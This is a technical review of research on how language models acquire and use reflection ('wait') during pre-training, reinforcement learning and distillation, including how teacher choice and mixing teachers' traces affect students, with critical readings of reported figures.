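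OLMo-3 is especially useful because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. After its main pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a further stage on selected data that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. A base model may therefore have already learned to reflect by imitation before anyone fine-tunes it. DeepSeek-V3-Base reflects without RL, but this doesn't show that it learned to do so from ordinary text.

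RL from the finished OLMo-3 base model raised the rate further, from 5.1 to 12.7. The increase depended on the training recipe. Another form of RL from the same base model did not make the word much more frequent, and one of the group's own RL runs eliminated it from the output of a model that had learned to use it through fine-tuning.

A more frequent "wait" isn't necessarily a better-placed one. To separate the two, Kou and colleagues used their planted-error test to compute

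$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}).$$

The hit rate (HR) is how often the model writes a reflection marker after a solution that contains an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is how often it writes one after a solution that doesn't. Sensitivity is $d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA})$, where $z$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Suppose training raises HR from 40% to 60% and FA from 10% to 22%. The model reflects more often, but $d'$ stays at about 1.03, so it is no better at telling solutions with errors from those without.

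RL made OLMo-3's reflection marker better at separating errors from correct steps, and also made it appear more readily. This is evidence that RL can improve the timing of reflection, though it comes from a single training run.

### Planted errors during pre-training

A model that rarely writes "wait" may still be able to reconsider when something prompts it to. The company Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, using 40 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-2. OLMo-2 suits this test because its 7-billion-parameter base model seldom writes "wait" unprompted (0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, by Kou and colleagues' count).

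In the main test, a stronger model adds small errors to a correct worked solution to a question, so that it leads to a wrong answer. The researchers then append "Wait," and the checkpoint being tested continues from there. Six datasets cover mathematics, code, logic and factual knowledge. A second version uses wrong solutions that the OLMo-2 models wrote themselves.

The 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of reflection after only 38 billion tokens of training, when it continued one faulty solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and started again step by step. Essential AI concludes that by 198 billion tokens this model showed reflection across mathematics, code, and verbal and logical reasoning.

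Essential AI paired model checkpoints with datasets and reports reflection in 231 of 240 pairings when the errors were planted, and in 154 of 240 when the errors were the models' own. A pairing counts if the checkpoint corrected even one example, so these figures do not mean that the checkpoints corrected errors at those rates.

Accuracy on problems with planted errors rose with the logarithm of pre-training compute (average correlation 0.76). On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.86 for correct answers that openly acknowledged a mistake and 0.01 for those that did not, so the improvement there came from open reflection.

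The models made less progress with their own errors. On GSM8K, compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often they acknowledged a mistake, but only 0.26 with how often they reached the right answer. These questions were harder because Essential AI kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. Still, as in Tsui's results for imitation, a model can learn to re-examine its work without having the knowledge to fix it.

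Essential AI also examined how "Wait," helps. It compared that prompt with no prompt and with "Wait, I made a mistake", and found that

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}},$$

where $e$ is the share of responses that openly acknowledge an error after "Wait,". The other two terms are the accuracy after the explicit admission and the accuracy without a prompt or an acknowledgement. If these are 50% and 10%, and $e$ is 40%, then "Wait," gives 26%. The word helps to the extent that it gets the model to admit a mistake.

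These tests show that a model can recover when prompted, but not whether it reconsiders at the right times. Every example contains an error, so a model that objected to everything would not score any worse for it. Essential AI also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the model just solved the problem again, which it would do more successfully as it got better at mathematics.

### A direction for reflection

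Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for reflection in a base model's output and internal activity. On its own, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its MATH-500 responses. They then gave it reasoning traces from a same-sized model distilled from R1, each cut off just before a "wait". With these traces, the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the distilled model.

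Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a hidden capacity for reflection. But base models tend to continue a text in its existing style, and R1's style makes "wait" likely. The base model may be matching that style rather than responding to a reason for doubt.

The group also recorded activations at the tokens just before a "wait", and at the same kinds of token where no "wait" followed. The two sets were clearly separate in both models. The difference between their averages, $v$, is a direction in the space of activations. To make reflection more or less likely, the researchers replaced the activation $h$ at one layer with

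$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\,\langle h, v\rangle.$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how strongly $h$ already points along $v$. The change multiplies the component of $h$ along $v$ by $1 + \alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$, so a positive $\alpha$ amplifies it and a small negative $\alpha$ shrinks it. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Amplified | Reduced | "Wait" appended |
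|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 84.1 / 4,755 | 87.4 / 9,458 | 83.2 / 3,716 | 85.5 / 10,122 |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 92.7 / 3,585 | 93.5 / 8,959 | 91.2 / 2,439 | 93.1 / 7,111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 / 1,294 | 56.8 / 2,671 | – | 46.0 / 3,986 |

Reducing the component shortened responses by up to 32% (not "more than 50%", as stated in the paper's text) and lowered accuracy only slightly. Amplifying it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 12 points. Extra length can't explain that gain, since appending "Wait" produced longer responses and added only 1.2 points.

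But better reflection is only one possible explanation. Base models are very sensitive to how a question is presented. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, adding a standard prompt template lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on the same test from 70.1% to 41.7%. Amplifying the direction might also have made Qwen2.5-7B work through problems more fully. The amplification slightly lowered that model's score on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues frame their question in terms of RL, but the reasoning models they tested were trained by distillation.

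### Imitation and RL from the same base model

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* compares distillation and reinforcement learning on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For the distilled version, the researchers had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned the base model on all the traces, including the 15% with wrong answers. The three RL models were existing public releases. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 runs for AIME and 8 for GPQA Diamond.

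| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 13,975 |
| DAPO (RL) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL (RL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 1,182 |

The paper attributes the difference to "flexible reasoning". The RL models mostly settle on a plan and follow it step by step, as the base model does. The distilled model tries an idea, expresses doubt about it and switches to another. GPT-4o counted how often each model tried a different approach and how often it monitored its own reasoning. The distilled model averaged about eight instances of each per AIME response, clearly more than the RL models. But its responses were also much longer, and a count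 per response tends to rise with length.

Banning words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" lowered the distilled model's score from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The ban also covered ordinary words that the model needed for other purposes. The two behaviors became less common but did not disappear. In one example, the model switched to Chinese and wrote that it might have missed some cases, so it had evidently learned more than the English words.

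Some of the RL models' errors came from quirks of their training and are weak evidence about whether RL can teach reflection. DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers, and on a MATH-500 problem it worked out a fraction but then answered with a whole number. Open-Reasoner-Zero sometimes broke off mid-sentence and guessed when it neared the length limit used in its training.

A fair comparison would use the same base model, problems and amount of compute, but only the base model is the same here. The distilled model was trained entirely on AIME problems, which gave it an advantage on AIME, although some of the RL training sets also included old AIME problems. The distilled model's own training used far less compute. The paper reports no more than 16 processors for a short run, whereas RL typically takes more than 64 for over 48 hours.

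That figure excludes R1's training. A developer who already has R1's traces can reasonably ignore that training, but it matters for where reflection comes from, because R1 is a much larger model that learned partly through RL. The experiment therefore compares a small model trained with RL to a small model trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek's test with a student of the same size has the same limitation. Isolating reflection would also require a third model, trained on equally accurate solutions without reflections.

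### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation, in which one or more teachers score the student's own text, lies between imitation and RL. It could improve the timing of reflection because the scores depend on the student's errors.

In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.2 both after the wrong 41 and after the right 33. The teacher gives it 0.5 after 41 and 0.05 after 33. The scores for the word are then

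$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = +0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.05}{0.2} = -1.4,$$

so training makes "Wait" more likely after the error and less likely after the right answer. SFT also teaches a student where not to write "Wait", but only at points in the teacher's text.

The reflection words may not account for most of the benefit. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* tests this without any training. While Qwen3-1.7B worked on 200 problems, four times each, the researchers replaced some of its tokens with ones a stronger model preferred, then let it continue.

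| Tokens replaced | Replacements per response | Reflection words added by the student | Length in tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.5 | 1,345 | 28.4 |
| random disagreements | 11 | 3.2 | 1,506 | 32.9 |
| reflection words | 14 | 8.4 | 2,156 | 34.9 |
| tokens the teacher found extremely unlikely | 4 | 3.1 | 1,594 | 38.4 |

Replacing tokens at reflection words made the student reflect more and write more, but it scored two points higher than random replacement, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Correcting the tokens that the teacher considered extremely unlikely gave the highest score with the fewest changes. Its lead over replacement at reflection words was not significant either (p = 0.07), and the list of reflection words included "no" and "well", which often have nothing to do with reflection. The student's parameters never changed,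 so the experiment measures how useful the teacher's corrections are but doesn't show what a student would learn from them.

The teacher may also fail to detect the student's errors. *OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions about images, where the teacher was given an enlarged view of the relevant detail and the student only the full picture. When the student misread the image, the teacher at first favored the right answer, but by about halfway through the student's faulty explanation it favored the wrong one.

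To recover the correction, Qiu and colleagues compared the teacher's predictions with the real detail, $p^+$, and with a blank image, $p^0$. They trained the student towards

$$q(v) \propto p^+(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^0(v)}\right)^{\beta},$$

which favors tokens that the image makes more likely. Suppose the next word of a wrong explanation has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.8 without it, while "wait" has 0.05 in both cases. With $\beta = 4$, the odds in favor of continuing fall from 12 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The method thus encourages reflection indirectly, by making the faulty continuation less attractive.

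Early in training, the student became more likely to write reflection words everywhere. Later, this increase faded at most positions but remained strong just before actual reflections. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the student learned when to reflect. However, they chose the positions by whether a reflection followed, not by whether the text contained an error, so the result shows that reflection became more selective but doesn't show whether it became more accurate. The smaller student averaged 80.4% accuracy on six image benchmarks, compared with 76.4% for ordinary on-policy distillation, which showed no comparable rise in reflection.

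A teacher model can fail to encourage reflection even when it has the correct solution. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, a 2026 study from Meta, Yin, Zhao and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher and showed it the correct solution. At the end of wrong answers to AIME problems, this teacher still assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping. Where the written solution did go on to reflect, the teacher assigned the reflection word a probability of only 22.0%.

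Yin and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest version of the student after every update, rather than keeping it frozen as usual, and added a second objective that favored shorter solutions. Over 200 steps, the student's probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from 92.6% to 26.3%, and that of writing the reflection word rose from 30.1% to 77.0%. These tests used only wrong solutions, so they don't show whether the student also became more likely to question correct ones.

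With its long reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four competition exams rose from 19.5% before training to 66.0% afterwards. With a frozen teacher and the same two objectives, it reached 41.0%. The standard frozen-teacher method gave 30.4%. Forcing that model to continue to 16,384 tokens by adding "Wait" raised its accuracy to only 30.8%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

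The original Qwen3-8B already scored 62.1% with its reasoning mode switched on, using about as many tokens as the newly trained version. The 4-billion-parameter model was similar, scoring 61.9% after training and 60.0% in its original reasoning mode. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 26.9% after training, well below its original 36.9%. The training may therefore have largely brought back a way of reasoning the models had learned earlier.

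## Which model's traces teach a student best?

Several groups have compared teachers by training copies of the same student model on different teachers' answers to the same questions. The teacher with the highest scores of its own often did not produce the best student.

### When the weaker model teaches better

Guha and colleagues used R1 as the teacher for most of their OpenThoughts experiments, then tried two others, including QwQ-32B. Switching from R1 to QwQ-32B for programming questions raised the student's average on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science by 1.9 points, and switching for mathematics questions raised it by 2.6 points. Yet QwQ-32B is weaker on average than R1, which led it by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming test, by 8 on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

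These averages combine gains and losses. When trained on the mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's student scored 6.8 points higher than R1's on mathematics but 4.0 points lower on programming. The other replacement, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was a much worse teacher than either. Its students averaged about 30%, compared with 44.2% for QwQ-32B's.

Some teachers' traces train better students than others even when all the answers are correct. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave the same 1.89 million questions to R1, Qwen3-235B and the 32-billion-parameter AM-Thinking-v1. They sampled each teacher repeatedly until an automatic check accepted its answer, then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's accepted responses. On AIME 2024, the student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's responses scored 84.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3-235B's student and 70.9% for R1's.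 On AIME 2025, the best and worst students were 19.4 points apart.

Tian and colleagues belong to the team that built AM-Thinking-v1, so an independent replication would be useful. They attribute the result to the quality of the model's traces, citing their low perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict. But perplexity doesn't explain the whole ranking. Qwen3-235B's traces had the highest perplexity of the three, and its student still beat R1's on three of the four tests.

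Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, pairing 11 teachers with five students. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and the researchers trained every student separately on each set of traces. The table shows eight of the teachers, ordered by their own scores. All figures are average percentage scores across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

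| Teacher | Its own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| R1 (later version) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
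| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored highest among the teachers but was not the best teacher for any of the five students. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the smallest teacher, came within a point of the best teacher for every student. It trailed the best teacher for Qwen3-14B by only 0.6 points, though Yang and colleagues cite that pairing as a case of a weak teacher failing a strong student.

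They also conclude that a teacher's value depends heavily on the student. The results support a milder claim, that the student matters but some teachers seem to be good or bad for most students of this size. R1 ranked second of the 11 teachers for Llama-3.1-8B and seventh for both Qwen2.5 students. But gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus took the last two places for every student, and QwQ-32B was always in the top three.

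### A measure of fit

A trace that the student could easily have written itself teaches it little, but a trace full of unfamiliar steps is hard to learn from. Yang and colleagues try to capture both problems in one number, the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR). A token's surprisal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability under the untrained student. Its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable at 1. For a trace $x$ with tokens $t_k$,

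$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}.$$

A low ratio is better because it means the tokens are fairly improbable, so the student has something to learn, but still rank near the top of its predictions. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum.

Suppose the student has just read the incorrect value 41 in the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6. The table shows three ways the teacher's text might continue, with an invented probability for each.

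| Next token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| "Conversely" | 0.001 | 60 | 6.91 | 8.7 |

A sequence of ten tokens like "So" has a ratio of 4.5. Replacing one with a token like "Wait" lowers the ratio to 11/4.31, or about 2.6, while using one like "Conversely" instead raises it to 69/8.92, or about 7.7. A measure based on probability alone would rank the ten predictable tokens highest.

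Yang and colleagues tested how well various measures predict the ranking of the 11 teachers for a given student. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 no relationship. The table gives averages over the five students, ignoring the sign.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |
| score based on length and word counts | 0.65 |
| average rank | 0.59 |
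| average length of the traces | 0.53 |
| quality as judged by a language model | 0.52 |
| average surprisal | 0.49 |
| share of correct answers | 0.33 |
| teacher's own score | 0.23 |
| teacher's size | 0.01 |

The correlation of 0.86 may be optimistic, because it depends on using a cap of 100. It drops to 0.82 with a cap of 500, and to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. If the group chose 100 because it worked best on these teachers, the measure will probably do less well on others.

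Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose a teacher from six candidates, given only 200 traces from each. It chose Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students, which was the best choice for three of them. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking also scored highest itself, so choosing the highest-scoring teacher would have given the same result. They did not include that rule in the comparison.

Selecting individual traces is a more convincing test of the ratio. For each problem, the ratio was used to select one of 33 traces from all the teachers. Students trained on these traces scored 6.4 to 8.4 points higher than students trained on randomly selected ones. Selecting the traces with the lowest surprisal changed the score by −0.6 to +3.2 points.

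### Why a trace has to stay within reach

The usual explanation for why fit matters is that a student's small departures from the teacher's style add up until the student reaches a point that no training trace covered. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, therefore look for traces that are correct and "reachable", meaning the student could plausibly have written each step.

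They had the student attempt each problem five times, then gave one of its wrong attempts to DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote five corrections. They discarded corrections with wrong answers, then chose the remaining correction whose first eight sentences after the error had the highest average log-probability under the student. In the invented trace, one correction might point out that 12 is a multiple of both numbers, while another might begin with the general formula for the size of a union of sets. Both lead to 33, but a small student is more likely to write the remark about 12.

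The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five tests, most of them school-level word problems.

| Training solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| teacher's own, written from the question alone | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| a random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| the correction most probable as a whole | 77.3 | – |
| the correction with the most probable first eight sentences | 79.0 | 80.0 |

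The probability the student assigned to a candidate was a useful guide here, although it was a poor one in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The results may differ because every candidate here corrected a mistake the student had made. All of them therefore contained something new, but they varied in how close they were to the student's own writing.

The prompts mattered more than the selection. Zhu and colleagues prompted the teacher for different kinds of correction depending on whether the student kept giving the same wrong answer or a different one each time. When they used one general prompt instead, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, below its score with ordinary teacher solutions. They measured only final accuracy, not whether errors build up, and the solutions were short, so the explanation remains untested for traces of thousands of steps.

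*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers, with nearly equal accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%. One had been trained with RL to write more concisely. The student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88% with the concise teacher. The paper suggests that a smaller student can't follow such compressed reasoning.

A teacher that is too different from the student can do damage even in on-policy distillation, where fit should matter less because the student trains on its own text. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports this for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 7.10 out of 100 on 172 competitive programming problems before distillation. One teacher was a copy of the student that Ma had improved with RL, which scored 14.65. Two larger teachers scored 34.99 and 30.42. After ten updates with the improved copy as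 teacher, the student scored 13.55, averaged over three runs. With either of the larger teachers, the student's score dropped below 4 in both runs, and its median reasoning length fell from about 57,000 tokens to under 4,000.

Ma measured fit by the average log-probability that each teacher assigned to the student's reasoning, and the student's improved copy scored highest. Before running a similar experiment in mathematics, Ma predicted the same outcome. A 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 47.4% to 55.2% with an RL-trained version of itself as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. However, both successful teachers were later versions of their students, and the mathematics teacher had also practised on the training problems. The experiments can't show whether an unrelated teacher that assigned the same probabilities would work as well. Ma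 also cites an earlier study in which the teacher closest to the student did not produce the highest accuracy.

### Physics, spacecraft and a quicker ranking

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, but *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three teacher models in theoretical physics. The student was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the training problems were synthetic, with answers a program could check. The researchers kept only the traces with correct answers.

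The student solved 39.4% of new problems of the same kind before training. It solved 58.4% after training on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.4% with gpt-oss-120b, 47.3% with Qwen3.5-122B, and 50.4% with all three combined. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weakest of the three teachers at these problems, so it probably supplied the fewest correct traces.

Woodward and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B's traces were the most similar to the student's own. gpt-oss-120b's traces were much shorter and contained less reflection and backtracking, while Qwen3.5-122B's were longer. The researchers did not test this explanation by measuring similarity or by changing one property at a time.

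The gains from the best teacher's traces also barely extended to problems written by people. Accuracy rose from 19.1% to 19.5% on problems adapted from research papers, and from 8.8% to 10.1% on problems from textbooks and lecture notes. RL on the same synthetic problems raised these scores to 25.0% and 14.4%. The group compared the teachers only on synthetic problems, so another teacher might have been better for the human-written ones.

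The teacher's ability also predicted the student's performance poorly in a very different field. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.07 between nine teachers' scores and their students' scores. Training failed with the two teachers that wrote the longest explanations, although those explanations averaged little more than 1,200 characters, far shorter than an o1-style trace.

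Generating thousands of long traces just to compare teachers takes a lot of compute. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead prompt each teacher to explain a set of problems in its own words, without solving them, and measure the student's average loss on the first 100 tokens. They expect the teacher whose explanations give the lowest loss to be the best. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from each of six teachers, teachers with higher loss tended to produce worse students.

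The method fails if it uses the start of the actual reasoning instead of the explanation. The table shows that loss and the student's average accuracy (%) on four mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Student's loss on the start of the reasoning | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.00 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7 |
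| gpt-oss-120b | 1.77 | 14.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.83 | 37.3 |

The rank correlation between low student loss and high accuracy is only about 0.09, and the second-best teacher had the highest loss. Jin and colleagues argue that a student's loss on reasoning is high partly because the reasoning contains useful new ideas, whereas its loss on an explanation reflects only unfamiliar wording. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a good trace must be partly unfamiliar. However, the test was small, with only six teachers and one student.

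The ranking of teachers may also change with the amount of training. Phi-4-reasoning-plus came second of six here, but last of three in Guha and colleagues' test with the same student and 31,600 examples, and last of 11 in Yang and colleagues' test with 5,000 problems. Jin and colleagues' 1,000 traces may have been too few to show the benefit of some teachers. The student trained on Qwen3.6-27B's traces scored 0% on both AIME exams, although the untrained model solved some problems on each in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest. Luo and colleagues saw similar drops after training small students on few long traces, and those students often recovered with more data.

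### Accuracy and error correction

All these comparisons rank teachers by how often the student's final answers are right. They don't count how many wrong candidate answers the student corrects, so the top-ranked teacher may not be the best one for teaching error correction.

Some evidence links accuracy with a reflective style. The word-count score in Yang and colleagues' comparison is higher for traces that are long and often use words such as "check", "verify", "perhaps" and "might". It predicted the ranking of teachers better than the student's probabilities did. But Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more repeated checks mainly improved students' first answers, with much smaller gains from later corrections. A teacher that checks its work often could therefore make students more accurate mainly by improving their first answers, without making them much better at finding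 mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to directly training a student to correct its own errors. In 90% of their examples, they gave the student one of its own wrong attempts and trained it to write a short diagnosis followed by a corrected solution. They report the student's accuracy on new problems, but not how often it corrected its own errors on them.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning either, as the title of a medical distillation study, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), indicates. Distillation raised the share of correct answers on 1,273 medical exam questions from 71.4% to 76.2%, mostly on questions the original model could already sometimes answer correctly. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question before training and took the most common one. Distillation made the right answer the most common in 123 of the 196 cases where it had been second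 most common, but in only 7 of the 48 where it had never appeared.

A teacher that rarely makes mistakes could greatly improve a student's accuracy but give it few examples of recovering from an error. A weaker teacher would supply more examples, but perhaps of errors the student would never make. To find out which is better for teaching error correction, researchers would have to train copies of the same student on different teachers' traces for the same problems, then count both the wrong answers each copy corrects and the right answers it changes to wrong ones.

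## Do traces from several models help or harm a student?

A student could learn more ways to solve a problem from several teachers' traces, but it could also learn conflicting habits. Chen, Du and colleagues found that mixing two good teachers' traces made a student less accurate. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, found that students with several teachers did better than students with one. The first group tested its students straight after SFT and the second after a further round of RL, which may explain part of the disagreement.

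### Mixing R1 and gpt-oss

Chen, Du and colleagues sort steps into four types and describe a model's style by its transition probabilities, $P(b' \mid b)$, the probability that a step of type $b$ is followed by one of type $b'$. If reflection follows 20 out of 100 deep-reasoning steps, that probability is 0.2. Four types give a table of 16 probabilities, and the correlation between two models' tables measures how similar their styles are. For R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the correlation was about 0.9.

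Large differences are still possible with a correlation that high. Suppose two teachers produce each type of step with these invented probabilities, regardless of the type of the previous step.

| | Routine operation | Deep reasoning | Reflection | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Teacher B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The tables for A and B have a correlation of 0.92, even though B reflects twice as often. The tables also don't record which earlier step a reflection refers to, or whether it is right.

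For the mixing test, R1 and gpt-oss answered the same 20,000 questions. The researchers trained a student, apparently Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 20,000 traces from one teacher or on 10,000 from each. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last three scores were matched to their mixtures by the order of a chart legend, so those matches are less certain than the rest.

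| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss only | 39.3 |
| R1 only | 34.0 |
| R1 first, then gpt-oss | 37.9 |
| gpt-oss first, then R1 | 31.9 |
| both in random order | 31.6 |

One mixture scored 37.9%, well above the 34.0% from R1 alone, so the paper's claim that mixing causes a marked drop relative to either teacher alone is too strong. If the legend order is right, a simple explanation for the two sequential results is that the student mostly resembles the teacher it was trained on last.

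The random mixture is better evidence of interference, because the student trained on it scored lower than students trained on either teacher's traces alone, and 5 points below their average. But the mixture contained only half as many gpt-oss traces as the gpt-oss set. A student trained on 10,000 gpt-oss traces alone would show whether R1's traces did harm or merely replaced better ones.

The mixed student's style was also unstable. When Chen, Du and colleagues compared transition tables from different samples of its output, the correlation never exceeded 0.8. For the teachers, it exceeded 0.95 once the samples were large enough. A student that wrote like R1 in some responses and like gpt-oss in others would vary, but its average should settle as the sample grows. The low correlation therefore suggests either that the student's behavior was more erratic than this or that the samples were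 too small.

Mixtures also did worse than the best single source in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze tests and Woodward and colleagues' physics test. *Merge-of-Thought Distillation* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports more varied results from four teachers: QwQ, R1, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The students were Qwen3 models that could already reason at length. Each teacher supplied one correct trace for every problem it could solve in two sets of 200 mathematics problems. The table gives the average of the AIME 2024 and 2025 scores, in per cent.

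| Student and problem set | Before training | R1 only | Best single teacher | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BOBA | 71.5 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, s1 | 71.5 | 65.7 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, BOBA | 74.6 | 70.9 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, s1 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, BOBA | 75.8 | 73.7 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, s1 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 77.6 | 76.5 |

Pooling traces beat the best single teacher for the smallest student but not for the two larger ones. It still improved every student, even though about a quarter of the pool came from R1, whose traces made every student worse when used alone. The comparison with the best single teacher is demanding because Shen and colleagues identified that teacher from the test scores. A developer choosing a teacher before testing could easily pick a worse one.

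Some of the benefit of pooling may come from repeating each trace less often. A full run had 250 training steps with 64 examples each, or 16,000 examples in all. A student with one teacher saw each of its 200 or so traces about 80 times, while a student with the pooled set saw each trace about 20 times.

### Several teachers, then RL

Zhang, Wu and Li kept the number of traces fixed and varied how many models wrote them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on a single teacher's solutions to computer-generated puzzles, and another copy on solutions from twelve teachers. They then trained both students with the same RL on mathematics problems. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the smaller of two puzzle collections. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

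| Test | Pass@1, one teacher | Pass@1, twelve teachers | Pass@64, one teacher | Pass@64, twelve teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 22 | 43 | 50 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.5 | 17 | 43 | 53 |
| MATH-500 | 34 | 65 | 81 | 83 |
| Minerva | 14 | 27 | 54 | 65 |

The largest gain, from 34.14% to 65.08% on MATH-500, probably reflects the choice of single teacher as much as the benefit of variety. A score of 34% after RL on mathematics is very low; R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 84% on the same test. The single teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from a later version of R1, and it may have been a poor choice for this student. The evaluation also stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, which would hurt a student that had learned to write very long traces. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, twelve teachers still led in 15 of 16 comparisons.

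More teachers were not always better. In a related experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and RL on a different set of puzzles, students with two teachers averaged 30.4% on the same four mathematics tests, while students with five averaged 21.5%. Each condition had one training run. Adding a teacher also changed the mix of models, so both the number of teachers and their identity could explain such differences.

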